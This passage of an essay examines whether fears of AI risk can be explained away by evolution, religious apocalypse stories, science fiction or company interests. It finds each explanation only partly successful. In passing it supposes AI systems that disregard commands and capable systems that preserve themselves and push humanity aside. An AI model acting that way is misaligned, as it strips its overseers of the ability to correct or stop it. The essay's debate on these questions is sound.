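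This explanation may well be right, but the fear would still be some evidence of danger. Wariness of strangers spread because strangers sometimes did attack. Missing an attacker was worse than a false alarm, so this wariness is probably oversensitive, like a smoke alarm that often goes off without a fire but is still more likely to go off in one. The Quillette article mentions the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, which makes people's palms sweat although they are safe. Their palms would also sweat on an unsafe bare ledge and stay dry in a car park, so sweating palms are weak evidence of a dangerous drop.

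An instinct formed among human strangers may not be able to distinguish between machines. The experiment by Złotowski and colleagues suggests that people's reactions do distinguish to some extent, since Americans felt more threatened by robots when they were told that the robots could disregard commands. But an instinct is less useful with a real system whose disobedience nobody has noticed yet, because people would not have the information those participants were given.

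### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a parody of arguments against AI risk, published on 1 April by researchers several of whom are known for taking that risk seriously. It claims to refute the idea that machines could ever be larger than humans. One of its seven arguments is that our ancestors had good reason to fear anyone bigger than themselves, who might beat them or steal their mates, and that human nature has had little time to adapt. According to the paper, this explains why many people, especially "alpha males" in Silicon Valley, fear supersized machines. It concludes that "we can safely assume this belief to be false" because the belief comes from evolution and not from evidence.

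The target is the last step and Pinker's remark about alpha males. Cranes are an obvious counterexample to the conclusion, so a story about ancestors and mates cannot have established it.

The parody works only because cranes exist, however. The Quillette article tells the same kind of story about ghosts, and its conclusion that they don't exist is true. The explanation of the fear is equally good in both cases, but people have looked for cranes and ghosts and found only cranes. The parody therefore shows that explaining a fear does not refute it, and leaves open whether rogue machines are more like cranes or ghosts. It also doesn't refute a careful critic who says only that the fear is no evidence. That critic would be right about cranes too, because people believe in cranes because they have seen them.

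In a mock-reproachful footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues remark that many academics who worry about supersized machines accept that the machines are unlikely to appear soon. These academics think distant or improbable events are worth preparing for, which is also why they support pandemic planning and seatbelts. By the same reasoning, a critic who brings the estimated chance of a catastrophe back down from 14 to 10 per cent has not given anyone a reason to stop preparing for it.

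### The Book of Revelation

A debunking argument is easier to make against the general public, most of whom haven't studied the question, than against experts who have published their reasoning. One of the more serious attempts against the experts comes from the study of religion. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation from the world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the modern version, people become immortal by leaving their bodies and copying their minds into machines.

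Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI matter more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than for policy, because they follow the same plot as religious accounts of the end. Thelot finds six stages in those accounts: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the warnings about AI, job losses are the suffering, a misaligned superintelligence is the threat and the engineer who aligns it is the saviour.

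This argument is weaker than Geraci's, partly because Geraci was writing mainly about the hopes of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, not about fears. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) also names these two as the movement's main authors, and describes Moravec's vision of a "Mind Fire" in which thinking machines spread across the universe. Thelot's flawed bodies, prophecy of liberation and final utopia all come from this optimistic literature. Someone who expects a paperclip maximiser to kill everyone predicts neither a heaven nor a chosen few who survive. Some writers do hold both the hopes and the fears, and Thelot counts Bostrom among the visionaries of technological salvation, so the argument has more force against them.

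Even where the plot fits, the resemblance does not show that the religious plot caused the belief. Any warning of a disaster that people might still prevent will contain a threat, a period of trouble and a possible rescue. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit planets. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares claims about catastrophe made by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and raises the concern that unnoticed religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overestimate the danger of AI relative to climate change. That may be so, but a reader could only find out by examining Ord's estimates, just as a reader of the climate scientists has to examine their measurements.

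Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which someone predicted the world would end. This is a better objection because it concerns the predictors' track record instead of their motives, and their long history of being wrong should make anyone cautious. But most of the predictions on the list came from religious believers, and their failures are weak evidence against an argument based on how machines pursue goals. The list also could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

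### Risks that came from novels

Critics can also use science fiction to question the experts' judgment. Turing and Good both referred to novels or stories in their warnings, and a critic might say that fiction determined which dangers they noticed.

Yudkowsky makes the best case for this charge. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he complains that more than half the people he tells about advanced AI immediately bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treat these stories as if they were history from another planet that may or may not repeat itself here. They do this even though they don't believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when nuclear war breaks out in the Terminator series.

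Yudkowsky gives two reasons why treating fiction as evidence misleads people. First, a storyteller has to choose one course of events and fill it with detail, and cannot write that the hero had a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying a crowbar. Second, most of the work of reasoning lies in narrowing down the possibilities. Singling out one possibility from a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no answers, and the future has vastly more than a thousand possibilities. By the time someone asks whether AI will put people in capsules as in *The Matrix*, a screenwriter has already done nearly all of the narrowing. Yudkowsky admits that he once made this mistake himself. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing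 about someone who never existed.

If the experts also got the question from films or novels, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example above, one expert's fear raises the estimated chance of danger from 10 to 14 per cent. A second expert's fear raises it to 20 per cent if the two reached their views independently, but leaves it at 14 per cent if both took the view from the same novel.

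But a novel can suggest an idea without being the evidence for it, just as a skin disease might have drawn Marx's attention to something he had good reason to believe. The expert needs evidence that would single out the idea for someone who had never read the novel. Omohundro and Bostrom try to provide it by starting from what it takes to pursue a goal. Their conclusions would also make poor films. Yudkowsky's essay contrasts cinema's marching robot armies with a superintelligence that wins at once using nanotechnology, though nanotechnology was also a favourite subject of science fiction.

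Lex Fridman's podcast interviews give some idea of how often people argue directly from the films. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract his guests' reasoning about AI. It found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones about the danger to humanity's existence. Four speakers relied on a hostile uprising of the Terminator or Frankenstein type, while twelve argued that a very capable system with the wrong goals would push humanity aside, often through instrumental goals such as preserving itself. Koçak and colleagues point out that what people say in public may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions, so the count cannot show that films had no influence on the twelve.

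The charge still has some force, because people who took their list of dangers from fiction would miss others. The essay quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Fiction also leaves out many slow and tedious dangers. These omissions are a reason to look for more dangers, but not to drop the one that novels happened to include.

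### Who profits from a warning

The commercial version of the argument is that companies gain from sounding dangerous. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies do something very different, and flood the debate with possible future risks. Saying that a product might end the world could make it seem powerful, and talk of the distant future may keep regulators away from present harms. Religion News Service quotes the science writer Adam Becker's wider claim that people who predict doom "serve the same interests" as people who predict salvation, even when they are sincere.

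This is a good debunking argument when the speaker is a company. If its executives would talk of extinction whether or not they believed in it, their talk should not change the 10 per cent. But Becker's claim is about who benefits, and a true warning can also benefit someone, as news of fires benefits firms that sell smoke alarms.

The commercial motive can also discourage companies from spreading fear, since frightened voters may demand rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or the regulators in its own favour, and treat it as an emergency in AI. The arguments they found most often used to support it were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. All three are arguments for leaving companies alone, and none depends on a warning of catastrophe.

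Money also cannot explain the warnings of people who had nothing to sell, such as Wiener. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said on television that the industry was "gambling with our lives", The Daily Wire (2026) mocked the coverage for presenting him as a Good Samaritan who had sacrificed a lucrative career. Giving up a salary does not make anyone right. But if critics attribute a warning to pay while the speaker is earning it, and look for another motive once the speaker has stopped, nothing the speaker does could count against their explanation.

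### The same test for hope and for calm

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can hold beliefs with suspect causes. This problem applies to optimists about AI at least as much as to pessimists. People who dread death have a motive to believe that they will one day copy their minds into machines, whether or not such copying is possible. Investors have an obvious motive to expect abundance. According to Geraci and Robinson, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces the hopes and fears in apocalyptic visions of AI to the same anxiety. If that origin counts against the fears, it also counts against the hopes.

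People who dismiss the danger also have motives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published on the website of their company, Mechanize, opens with "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They would have a reason to reject the charge even if it were true, so their rejection alone is little evidence of safety. But readers can check their argument that the stories are unfalsifiable without knowing who pays them. The writer Cory Doctorow's 2016 article, listed in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), should likewise be judged on its arguments. Its title promises to explain "why smart people believe dumb things about our future AI overlords", which assumes the beliefs are false and moves on to why people hold them, a habit C. S. Lewis called Bulverism.

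Ignorance can also make people less afraid. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read it. Kahane cites a similar suspicion about why almost all philosophers accept a famous thought experiment against the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, and few of them go on to become philosophers. Similarly, people who find the arguments about AI unconvincing seldom make a career of AI safety, so agreement among those who do is weaker evidence that the arguments are sound than it would otherwise be.

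Much of the disagreement remains even with the motives on both sides set aside. Koçak and colleagues found that about two thirds of the disputes over humanity's survival stemmed from differences over causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent from differences over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.
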